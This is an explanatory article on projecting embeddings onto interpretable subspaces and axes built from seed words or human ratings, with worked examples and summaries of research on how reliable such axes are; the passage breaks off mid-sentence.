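# Interpretable subspaces of embedding spaces and the information lost by projecting onto them

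## Embeddings, subspaces and orthogonal projection

An embedding is a vector of real numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to a word, a text or an image. Items with related meanings usually lie close together in the embedding space. Search engines, classifiers and language models compute with these vectors, but people find them hard to interpret because each consists of a few hundred or a few thousand unlabelled numbers. One remedy is to describe each embedding using only directions that people can name, such as small to large or safe to dangerous. These directions are called axes, and the set of all their linear combinations is an interpretable subspace. Orthogonal projection keeps the part of each embedding that lies in this subspace and discards the rest. The size and content of the discarded part depend on both the embeddings and the choice of axes.

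### Embeddings and their entries

Vectors of this kind are older than neural language models. Widdows, Kitto and Cohen (2021), in *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence*, trace them to the document search systems of the 1960s. Such a system stores a table with one row for each term and one column for each document, and each cell records how much the term appears in the document. Each row is a vector whose entries have a plain meaning, because each entry corresponds to a particular document.

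Bruza, Widdows and Woods, in *A Quantum Logic of Down Below*, give a word vector that is just as easy to read. It comes from Hyperspace Analogue to Language, which slides a window over a collection of texts and increases the weight of each pair of words inside the window, by more when the words are closer together. In a collection of 21,578 Reuters news items from the 1980s, the vector for "Reagan" has the value 5,259 for "president", 1,451 for "trade", 687 for "Iran" and 547 for "arms".

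The entries of learned embeddings have no such labels, and there is a mathematical reason not to expect any. Many models use embeddings only through their inner products (defined below) with other vectors. Rotating all the vectors together preserves every inner product, so the rotated embeddings fit the training data equally well. But the rotation mixes the entries. If one entry stood for size before the rotation, none does afterward, although the space still has a direction for size. The argument is weaker for deep networks, which also contain operations that act on each entry separately.

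The inner product of two vectors x and y is the sum of the products of their entries, x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. It defines the length of a vector, ‖x‖ = √(x·x), the distance between two vectors, ‖x − y‖, and the angle θ between them, through cos θ = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It is the usual measure of similarity between embeddings. For vectors of length one, it ranks neighbours in the same order as distance does, because ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. An embedding space in which closer vectors have more similar meanings is also called a semantic space.

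### Subspaces and the nearest point

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains the zero vector, the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. In three dimensions the subspaces are the origin alone, the lines through the origin, the planes through the origin and the whole space. The span of some vectors is the set of all their linear combinations, which is the smallest subspace that contains them. The dimension of a subspace is the number of linearly independent vectors needed to span it. The orthogonal complement of a subspace S, written S⊥, consists of all vectors perpendicular to every member of S. In three dimensions, the complement of a plane through the origin is the line through the origin perpendicular to that plane.

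The projection theorem states that for any closed subspace S of a Hilbert space and any vector x in the space, exactly one point p in S is nearest to x. This p is also the only point in S for which the residual, r = x − p, is perpendicular to every vector in S. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Ordinary n-dimensional space is the most familiar example.

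Half of the theorem is just Pythagoras. Suppose that x − p is perpendicular to S, and take any other point s of S. The vector p − s lies in S, so it makes a right angle with x − p, and

‖x − s‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − s‖².

If p lies in the subspace S and the residual x − p is perpendicular to S, then ‖x − s‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − s‖² for every s in S. The right-hand side is larger than ‖x − p‖² unless s equals p, so p is the only nearest point to x in S. Conversely, if p is the nearest point, the residual is perpendicular to every vector in S. If it were not perpendicular to some vector b in S, a small step from p in the direction of b or −b would come closer to x.

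A subspace must be closed to guarantee that every point has a nearest point in it. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. In the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum, the sequences with only finitely many nonzero entries form a subspace that is not closed. The sequence x = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) belongs to the large space, since its squares add up to 4/3, but not to the subspace. Cutting x off after ten entries gives a member of the subspace at a distance of about 0.0011 from x, and cutting it off after eleven halves that distance. The distances approach zero, but no member of the subspace is at distance zero from x, so x has no nearest point there.

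This cannot happen with embeddings, which have finitely many entries, because every subspace of a finite-dimensional space is closed. Whether a subspace is closed matters only when the vectors are functions, as in Fourier analysis or in the kernel methods of machine learning, which treat data points as members of a function space that may have infinite dimension. Widdows and colleagues give the example of a square wave, which is the limit of sums of the terms sin(nx)/n for odd n. Each partial sum is a finite combination of sines, but the square wave is not, so the finite combinations form a subspace that is not closed.

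### The projection matrix

In n dimensions the nearest point has a formula. Let the columns of the matrix B be independent vectors that span S, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. Every point of S has the form Bc for some list of coordinates c. The residual x − Bc has to be perpendicular to every column, so Bᵀ(x − Bc) = 0, and solving for c gives c = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀx. The projection of x is therefore Px, with

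P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors, BᵀB is the identity matrix and the formula simplifies to P = BBᵀ. If the axes are not orthogonal, the formula still needs the middle factor, (BᵀB)⁻¹. P depends only on the subspace. For example, (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) span the same plane as (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so both pairs give the same matrix.

A matrix P is an orthogonal projection exactly when P² = P and Pᵀ = P. The first identity means that projecting a second time changes nothing, since Px already lies in S. The second makes the projection orthogonal. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) satisfies only the first. It sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), although the nearest point on the horizontal axis is the origin. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) also uses the fact that the diagonal entries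 of P sum to the dimension of the subspace. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity, projects onto the orthogonal complement and so gives the residual.

Because Px and the residual are perpendicular, squared length splits into two parts:

‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖².

The ratio ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖² is the share of a vector x's squared length that is kept under the projection P. It is the simplest of several measures of loss, but an example with two vectors shows how little one can learn from it.

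Suppose we project u = (3, 1, 2) and v = (3, 1, −2) onto the plane of the first two coordinates. The matrix P sets the third entry to zero, so both vectors become (3, 1, 0). Their residuals are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2).

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of u | 14 | 10 |
| Squared length of v | 14 | 10 |
| Distance between u and v | 4 | 0 |
| Cosine between u and v | 0.43 | 1 |

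The projection keeps 10/14, or about 71%, of each vector's squared length but removes everything that distinguishes u from v. If the first two coordinates stood for size and danger, u and v would have identical descriptions after projection. Their difference, (0, 0, 4), lies entirely in the complement, so Pu − Pv = P(u − v) = 0. The inner product of u and v is the sum of the inner product of their projections and that of their residuals, here 6 = 10 − 4. The cosine rises because the projection removes the residuals, which point in opposite directions and contribute the −4.

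### Centring

A subspace always passes through the origin, but a cloud of embeddings may lie far from it. When it does, the share of squared length that projection keeps depends heavily on the cloud's position and much less on how the embeddings differ from one another. Researchers therefore usually centre the data first by subtracting the mean m from every vector. Projecting the centred vector and then adding the mean back sends x to m + P(x − m), the point nearest to x on a copy of the subspace shifted to pass through m.

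In the example, the mean of u and v is (3, 1, 0), and the centred vectors are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). The plane keeps none of their squared length, because the 71% it kept before centring came entirely from the mean. Centring does not change distances, since the mean cancels in every difference, but it can change cosines. Here it changes the cosine between the two vectors from 0.43 to −1.

The mean subtracted before fitting a subspace can greatly affect how much information the subspace keeps. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted 20-dimensional subspaces to a language model's activations (the vectors it computes at its inner layers) for positive reviews alone. They then computed the difference between the average positive and average negative activation for reviews from a domain left out of the fitting, and measured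 how much of its squared length the subspace kept. In the model Gemma 2 2B, the subspace kept 52.3% when they had centred the positive reviews on their own mean, and 78.1% when they had used a centre shared with the other fits. Subtracting the positive reviews' own mean removes their offset from the negative ones, which is a large part of what distinguishes the two groups. When they fitted a subspace to both kinds of review at once, the choice of mean made almost no difference (75.5% against 75.4%).

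### Subspaces as concepts

In an older tradition, a subspace represents a concept. The intersection of two subspaces serves as "and", their joint span as "or", and the orthogonal complement of a subspace as "not". According to Widdows and colleagues, Hermann Grassmann discussed all three operations in the 1860s. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann turned them into a logic in 1936 while studying quantum mechanics, and it has since been known as "quantum logic".

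The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* explains that closed subspaces and orthogonal projections correspond one to one, so the logic of subspaces is also a calculus of projection matrices. If two projections P and Q commute (PQ = QP), they behave as in classical logic: "and" is PQ, "or" is P + Q − PQ, and "not" is I − P. If they don't commute, the distributive law can fail. Let A, B and C be three different lines through the origin of a plane. "B or C" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is A. But A meets each of the other two lines only at the origin, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is only the origin.

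"Or" is the operation furthest from ordinary usage, because the span of two lines contains every point between them. Widdows and colleagues compare two remarks about a journey. Someone told that a town is 70 or 80 miles away will accept 74 miles, but someone told that buses leave at 9 or 11 will not expect one at 10. The span suits the first kind of "or". "Not" also differs from its classical counterpart, since the vector u above lies in neither the plane of the first two coordinates nor its orthogonal complement, but has a nonzero component in each.

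Negation was nonetheless an early practical success. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied it to word vectors. The vector for "suit" mixes the garment with the legal action. To search for the garment, one projects "suit" onto the orthogonal complement of "lawsuit", which removes the "lawsuit" direction and keeps the residual. A Boolean search that excludes the word "lawsuit" still returns documents full of related legal terms. The projection weakens these terms too, because their vectors point in much the same direction as "lawsuit". In experiments that Widdows and colleagues review, it reduced occurrences of the unwanted word's synonyms and neighbours by up to 76% compared with Boolean methods.

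The scheme is awkward as an account of meaning. In *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020), *not dog* is the identity matrix minus the projection onto the vector for "dog". In a 300-dimensional space, this makes "dog" a line and "not dog" a 299-dimensional subspace, which is hard to treat as a concept of the same kind. Bruza and colleagues point out that three vectors can be independent even if they point in nearly the same direction. They then span all of three-dimensional space, just as three perpendicular vectors do, so a narrow concept and a very broad one get the same representation. Bruza and colleagues propose treating a vector as part of a span when its distance from the span is small, though they concede that what counts as small is partly subjective.

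Ishibashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities*, adopted a graded test of this sort for pretrained embeddings. They represent a set of words by the span of its embeddings. The embedding of "boy" will rarely lie exactly in the span of other masculine nouns, so they define the degree of membership as the largest cosine between the word's vector and any vector in the subspace. By the projection theorem, the projection Px attains this maximum, so the degree of membership is ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖, or about 0.85 for u and the plane above. This approach worked better than comparing individual vectors for judging sentence similarity and for finding further members of a word set. The difficulty with spans remains, however, because in n dimensions any n words with linearly independent embeddings span the whole space, which gives every word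 full membership.

Moreira and colleagues train a model to produce a subspace for each concept or sentence, rather than building spans from existing word vectors. Gradient-based training requires quantities that vary smoothly, but a subspace's dimension is a whole number. They therefore replace P with a soft projection, X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, where the columns of X are learned vectors and λ is a small positive number. Each direction in the subspace then has a gain between 0 and 1. Applying the matrix twice turns a gain of 0.75 into 0.56, so P² = P no longer holds exactly and the logical operations become approximate.

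They tested this on 600 pairs of a premise and a compound statement, asking whether the premise implied the statement. On statements with a negated part, models with ordinary vectors scored between 49% and 69%, where 50% is chance, and the subspace models scored between 90% and 96%. The gap is partly due to the rule for combining vectors. Ordinary vectors have no operation for "not", so the comparison used subtraction, a common but crude substitute. On statements with parts joined by "and", the vector models used averages and scored between 83% and 91%, while the subspace models scored between 95% and 97%.

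*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses soft projections, to steer language models. Its projection matrices, called conceptors, keep more of a direction the more the activations for a concept vary along it. "Not" is again I − C for a conceptor C, and "and" and "or" reduce to the intersection and the span when the projections are hard. The usefulness of these operations depends on the overlap between two subspaces, which runs from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. Sentiment and political leaning had an overlap of about 0.19, so negating sentiment left at least 80% of the political structure in place, but the two had too little in common for "and" to mean much. Attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights had an overlap of about 0.50, and both "and" and "and not" gave informative results.

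## Defining an axis from pairs of opposite words

The usual way to find a direction with a known meaning is adapted from a psychology questionnaire. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as dirty to clean, good to bad or big to small. A word's ratings form a short vector with named entries, and Osgood's group found that three underlying factors account for much of the variation across many such scales. In an embedding space, the line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" can serve as a similar scale without any raters, with another word's projection onto the line as its rating.

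### From word pairs to scores

Researchers call the words that define an axis seed words or anchors. Suppose there are k pairs. In pair i, pᵢ is the embedding of the word at one end of the axis ("large") and qᵢ is the embedding of its opposite ("small"). The procedure has four steps.

1. Subtract the vectors in each pair: dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ.
2. Divide each difference by its length, so that uᵢ = dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖ has length one.
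3. Average the uᵢ and divide the average by its own length. The result is the axis a.
4. Score any other embedding x by the inner product x·a, or by the cosine between x and a.

The subtraction is necessary because opposites tend to have similar embeddings. People discuss poverty and wealth with many of the same words, such as "money", so the vector for "rich" lies close to the one for "poor" (Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley, 2024, *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*).

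For example, suppose a two-dimensional space in which the first entry represents size and the second a topic shared by both seed words. Let "large" be (1, 5) and "small" be (−1, 5), which have a cosine of 0.92. Let "mouse" be (−1, 3) and "elephant" be (1, 1). The inner product with "large" is 14 for the mouse and 6 for the elephant, so ranking by this product alone would put the mouse as the bigger animal. The difference between the seed words is (2, 0), which gives the axis (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. On this axis, the mouse scores −1 and the elephant 1.

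Step 2 gives every pair the same weight. Many researchers skip it, and pairs with longer differences then count for more. Skipping it also makes the pairing irrelevant, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/k) Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ) = (1/k) Σpᵢ − (1/k) Σqᵢ.

One can subtract the mean vector of one list of words from the mean vector of another, even if the lists have different lengths. This helps with words that have no natural opposites, such as first names.

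The inner product x·a = ‖x‖ cos θ depends on the length of x, so it can rank words differently from the cosine. A word at (2, 6) in the example has an inner product of 2 with the axis, twice the elephant's, but a cosine of only 0.32 against the elephant's 0.71. If all embeddings have length one, the two rules agree. Orthogonal projection uses the inner product, since the projection of x onto the axis is (x·a)a. Centring the embeddings by subtracting their mean m leaves the axis unchanged and subtracts m·a from every inner product. This preserves the order of the words and the gaps between them, but it can change the order of the cosines.

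### Averages and principal components

One pair is rarely enough to define an axis, because two words almost never differ in only one respect. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in a 300-dimensional embedding of words from Google News. They note that "man" is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people in general, and that "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Because of these extra meanings and random variation in the word counts, the difference vectors for gendered pairs are not parallel.

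"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" first tested ten pairs of gendered words separately. Crowd workers listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that they associated with gender stereotypes, such as "sewing". The paper then used each pair to classify 100 words of each kind as female or male, according to which member of the pair was closer. The pair "she" and "he" classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words correctly. The figures were 75% and 87% for "Mary" and "John", and 84% and 75% for "female" and "male", so the pair that names the concept most directly was among the weaker ones.

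Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first principal component of the ten differences instead of their average. For differences uᵢ of length one, the average points along the unit vector a that maximises Σ uᵢ·a, while the first principal component maximises Σ (uᵢ·a)². Squaring favours a direction that fits some pairs very well over one that fits all of them moderately. It also removes the sign, so reversing a pair does not change the axis, but the user has to decide afterward which end is which.

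Suppose two pairs have the difference (1, 0) and a third, badly chosen pair has the difference (0, 3). The four possible axes are as follows.

| | Average | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Differences as they are | (0.55, 0.83) | (0, 1) |
| Differences scaled to length one | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 0) |

The principal component points along the direction shared by the two pairs that agree if the differences are scaled, but along the one long difference if they are not. The average still tilts toward the odd pair after scaling. The scaling in step 2 therefore matters more for principal components than for averages.

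Software for principal component analysis usually first subtracts the mean of the data, which is a mistake when the data are differences between paired words. The differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1) all point mainly along the first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), whose first principal component is (0, 1). This removes the direction the pairs share and returns the one in which they differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each pair from both of its words, which turns pᵢ and qᵢ into dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 and preserves the shared direction.

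Principal components also show whether one axis is enough. The first component accounted for most of the variance in the ten gender pairs, whereas the variance in ten random vectors in 300 dimensions was spread far more evenly. If two or three components had stood out, gender would have needed a two- or three-dimensional subspace. According to Stoltz and colleagues, averages and principal components give much the same axis in most other cases.

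Bolukbasi and colleagues also scored occupations using only the line between "she" and "he". The scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' judgements of how stereotypically female or male each occupation was, and 0.81 with scores from GloVe, a different embedding algorithm, trained on web pages. But the gender direction (the principal component) accounts for little of an occupation's embedding. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with it was 0.08. An embedding with that cosine keeps 0.08², or 0.64%, of its squared length when projected onto that direction.

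The same work also found that "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out, so a score of zero need not mean neutral. An axis can also carry meanings that its seed words do not name. On an axis from "football" to "softball", the five occupations nearest the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction, "receptionist" lost 67% of its similarity to "softball" and "pitcher" lost about 0%.

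### How well the scores match human ratings

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran the widest test of seed-word axes in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion words of web text. Their nine categories, most with 50 members, were animals, clothing, professions, weather phenomena, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Their 17 features were age, arousal, cost, danger, gender, intelligence, location (indoors or outdoors), loudness, political leaning, religiosity, size, speed, temperature, valence (good or bad), wealth, weight and wetness.

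Not every feature suits every category, so Grand and colleagues used their own judgement and a survey of 50 people to choose 56 combinations. For each combination, 25 people placed every item on a slider between the two ends of the scale. They dropped four combinations, such as cities by temperature, because the raters barely agreed with one another, which left 52.

Each axis was computed from three words at each end, without human ratings. For danger, the words were "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. The axis was the average of the nine possible differences between word vectors from opposite ends, which equals the difference between the average vectors of the two ends.

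The median correlation between scores and average ratings was 0.47, and half of the correlations lay between 0.21 and 0.65. For a typical combination, the scores accounted for about 22% of the variance in the ratings. Correcting for noise in the ratings raised the median correlation to 0.52. Grand and colleagues also counted how often the axis put two items in the same order as the raters did. The median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures were statistically significant in 32 of the 52 combinations.

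The results varied greatly with the feature and the category:

| Feature | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.94 (first names) | 0.70 (animals) |
| Danger | 0.79 (weather) | 0.38 (sports) |
| Size | 0.70 (mythological creatures) | 0.14 (cities) |
| Intelligence | 0.65 (first names) | 0.08 (animals) |
| Location | 0.65 (sports) | −0.13 (professions) |
| Religiosity | 0.46 (cities) | −0.11 (states) |
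| Cost | 0.02 (states) | −0.16 (cities) |

The method also failed for animals by loudness (−0.08), animals by weight (0.07), sports by speed (0.03) and cities by arousal (0.00). Disagreement among the raters explains little of these failures, since the typical reliability of the ratings was 0.94 and reliability was only loosely related to the method's success.

The pattern of failures suggests at least two causes. The cost axis failed in all three categories that Grand and colleagues tried, which suggests that the axis itself is at fault. The same is probably true of the weight axis. The size axis reached 0.67 for animals, and large animals are mostly heavy, so the embeddings seem to contain information about weight. Words such as "heavy" and "light" have many other uses, which may have spoiled the axis. The intelligence axis, however, worked for first names and sports but failed for animals,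 so the fault there must lie with the animals' embeddings or with some other property of animals that varies along the axis. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may write about some properties too rarely or too inconsistently for an embedding to capture them.

The method's successes do not depend only on a few extreme items, such as whales and mice. Among the 32 significant combinations, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. The human ratings also became less reliable without these items, and Grand and colleagues found no sign that the method's performance fell more than the ratings' reliability. Using only one end of each scale reduced the median correlation over all 52 combinations to 0.06, which confirms on real data that the subtraction is essential.

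The median also varied with the embedding. It was 0.41 with fastText and 0.33 with word2vec, two other methods that give each word a single vector. It was 0.26 with ELMo and 0.42 with BERT, which compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, later built axes for BERT using a method meant to reduce the problem of opposites having neighbouring vectors.

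### Close on one axis and far apart on another

Grand and colleagues wanted to capture judgements that a single measure of similarity cannot express. For example, dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous. The distance between their embeddings is one number, so it cannot reflect both facts.

Scores on an axis can show which property two words differ in, because the difference between the scores of x and y on an axis a is (x − y)·a, which depends on the direction of x − y as well as its length. Suppose the first coordinate stands for size and the second for danger, and let the dolphin be (3, 1, 2) and the alligator (3, 5, 1). Their difference is (0, −4, 1), with a length of about 4.1. This difference is perpendicular to the size axis, so both animals score 3 for size. It lies almost entirely along the danger axis, where the dolphin scores 1 and the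 alligator 5.

Because a has length one, the difference between two words' scores is at most the distance between their embeddings. Words that are close in the full space are therefore close on every axis, but words with equal scores may be far apart in the full space, like u and v in the earlier example.

Axes can separate features only if they point in different directions. If the size and danger axes were nearly parallel, any two animals of similar size would also get similar scores for danger. In GloVe, the vector difference between opposite words for one feature had an average cosine of 0.095 with the axis for another feature, so most of the axes were close to perpendicular.

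### How far scores depend on seed words, training and corpus

A number called the random seed (unrelated to seed words) determines the random choices made in training an embedding model. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used two algorithms and three collections of text, one from Wikipedia and two from Reddit. For each combination of algorithm and collection, they trained 32 models that differed only in the random seed. They scored words for gender with 23 pairs of seed words and three scoring rules.

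The random seed made little difference to most words' scores. Du and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It exceeded 0.6 for most words and most pairs. Agreement was lower for rare words. In one set of models, it fell below 0.5 for 0.1% of the full vocabulary, ten times the share among 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" gave more consistent scores than plural ones such as "boys" and "girls".

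The 23 pairs also had a Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the items in a test measure the same thing, that was mostly above the customary threshold of 0.7. But alpha rises with the number of items. If k items have equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 gives an alpha of about 0.7. A high alpha therefore means that the average over all 23 pairs is dependable, but any two pairs may still rank words quite differently. This fits earlier work that Du and colleagues cite, in which the choice of gender pairs greatly affected the measured bias.

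The three scoring rules agreed least. The first was the difference between two cosines, cos(x, p) − cos(x, q). The second was the inner product of x with (p − q)/‖p − q‖. The third counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female. Intraclass correlations between the rules were low for most words and pairs, although ordinary correlations between any two rules' scores were 0.84 to 0.92. Differences in scale may explain part of the disagreement. If all vectors have length one, the cosine difference equals x·(p − q), which is the inner-product score multiplied by ‖p − q‖. The two rules then rank words identically for any one pair but weight the pairs differently in an average. If the vectors differ in length, the inner product also depends on the length of x.

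Results can also change with the corpus. Eight words related to mathematics gave consistent gender scores in models trained on a Reddit forum about science, but not in models trained on one about history. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) found that small changes to the training texts, such as including particular documents, can considerably shift the distances between neighbouring words, especially in small corpora. They advise training several models on random resamples of the texts and averaging the results.

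A stable score can still be wrong. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared embeddings with surveys of how people see various social groups, on 17 dimensions of meaning. The embeddings matched the surveys closely on average, but much better for gender than for race. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) examined axes from European to African first names in three embeddings, using 180 everyday words that raters had judged racially neutral. In an embedding trained largely on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of these words fell on the European side. Recomputing the axis 1,000 times, each time from a random 80% of the names, never reversed this lean. The raters agreed poorly on which words were neutral, but a few badly chosen words are unlikely to explain such a uniform lean. As with "male" and "female", a score of zero does not mean a word is neutral, so scores are safer for comparing words than for deciding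 which side a word belongs on.

### Checking an axis

The easiest check is whether the differences between the words in each pair point the same way. Boutyline and Johnston compared several ways of predicting how accurate an axis will be, and the most successful was PairDir, which measures how nearly parallel these differences are. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a software package that implements PairDir, applies it to eight pairs for softness and hardness and reports an average of 0.17. "Soft" and "hard" scored 0.30, but "delicate" and "dense" scored −0.004, so that pair contributes almost nothing to the shared direction.

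To repair the pair, Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 words in place of "delicate", kept the 100 with the highest PairDir and chose among them by hand. The manual choice is necessary because a word can improve the geometry without fitting the concept. When text2map tested 100 random words as opposites of "dense", the best was "vomitous", with a score of only 0.06.

Comparing each difference with the finished axis overstates how well the pairs agree, because the axis is an average that includes that difference. Eight mutually perpendicular differences of equal length have a cosine of 0 with one another, yet each has a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with their average. Leaving out one pair at a time avoids this problem. One computes the axis from the other pairs and checks that it puts the two omitted words in the right order, which a random direction would do half the time. One can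 also rescore the words of interest each time and report how far their scores move.

When one pair is omitted to test whether it agrees with the others, its words must not appear in the remaining pairs. Grand and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.533 between one of the nine differences for a feature and the average of the other eight, but all nine differences are built from the same six words. Six unrelated words with perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.43, so 0.533 overstates how well the seed words agree.

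In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues propose a check on the whole list of seed words. They generate artificial documents that begin with seed words and gradually replace them with other words, then fit a line that predicts each document's similarity to the axis from its share of seed words. A steep slope means that the axis responds strongly to its own seed words. They validate the measure against dictionaries of rated words and social media posts labelled by experts, and provide baselines for judging whether a slope is large.

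These checks test only whether the seed words agree with one another. Human ratings are needed to detect when the words agree on something other than the intended meaning. Stoltz and colleagues built one direction for each of five senses by contrasting its seed words with those of the other senses. They tested each direction on the 80 words that people had rated as most strongly tied to that sense, leaving out the seed words. Between 84.5% and 100% of the test words scored in the top 30% of the vocabulary. This was a fairly easy test because it used only extreme cases.

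A stricter test correlates scores with ratings across the full range of items, as Grand and colleagues did. The items should come from the category that the user wants to describe, since a size axis that works for animals may fail for cities. There should also be enough items to estimate the correlation precisely. For 34 animals rated by speed, the correlation was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.58. The ratings must not have been used to guide the choice of seed words, to fit the axis directly, or to correct an axis built from seed words, as in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024).

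## Fitting directions to human ratings and labelled examples

When people have rated or labelled some of the items, one can fit an axis to those judgements instead of relying on seed words. The labels may be binary, such as dangerous or not dangerous, or graded, such as an average rating from 1 to 5. A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from embeddings. A linear probe computes x·w + b for an embedding x. Its weight vector w is a direction in the embedding space, and dividing w by its length gives an axis.

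### Three estimators

Suppose the items fall into two classes with mean embeddings m₊ and m₋. The simplest direction is the difference of the class means,

d = m₊ − m₋.

An axis from seed words is a special case, with the seed words as the only labelled examples.

A linear classifier also takes account of how much the embeddings vary within each class. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, the most accurate classifier has the weights

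w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋).

Linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and support vector machines are all designed to separate the classes, but they use different criteria to set the weights.

Ridge regression can use graded ratings. Let the rows of X be the centred embeddings and let y hold the centred ratings. Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where the penalty λ keeps the weights small, and the solution is

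w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

These formulas can give quite different axes. Suppose the within-class covariance Σ is diag(4, 1), so the first coordinate has a variance of 4 within each class and the second a variance of 1, and the mean difference is (2, 1). The classifier direction is then (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean difference. The classes lie further apart on the first coordinate but also vary more there, so the classifier gives it less weight. The class means are 1.41 standard deviations apart along the classifier direction and 1.21 along the mean difference. For two normal classes of equal size, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 76% of items correctly along the classifier direction and 73% along the mean difference.

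Ridge regression gives directions between these two, depending on the penalty λ. For n items in two equal classes labelled 1 and −1, its weight vector is proportional to (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹d. With no penalty, this gives the classifier direction. With λ/n = 2, it gives (1/3, 1/3), which weights both coordinates equally, and with a very large penalty, the direction approaches that of the mean difference. The penalty therefore changes the direction of the axis as well as the size of the weights.

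### Reading off a property or describing a difference

The classifier direction is suited to predicting a property from an embedding, while the mean difference describes how the classes differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the distinction using brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), and the second channel has a large weight even though it contains none of the signal.

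In another of their examples, the class means differ by (3, 0), but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second channel, where the classes have the same mean. Using both channels raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. Reading the weights as a description of the classes would wrongly suggest that the classes differ mostly in the second channel. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ corrects this, since Σw = d, the difference between the class means.

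Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the mean difference with the weights of a support vector machine as directions for features in image classifiers. They added known features to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and defined the true direction as the change in a network's activations when the feature was added. The mean difference was closer to this direction in every convolutional layer of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets, but the support vector machine separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the true direction is also defined by a difference between images with and without the feature.

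The choice also affects what a projection discards. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, projecting onto the classifier direction keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the squared length of the difference between the class means. The other 36% remains in the residual, even though the classifier direction separates the classes better than any other single direction.

### Combining seed words with ratings

Ratings are expensive, and a typical set covers far fewer words than the embedding has dimensions. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, therefore combined ratings with seed words. For words with embeddings xᵢ and ratings yᵢ, they first look for a direction f that minimises

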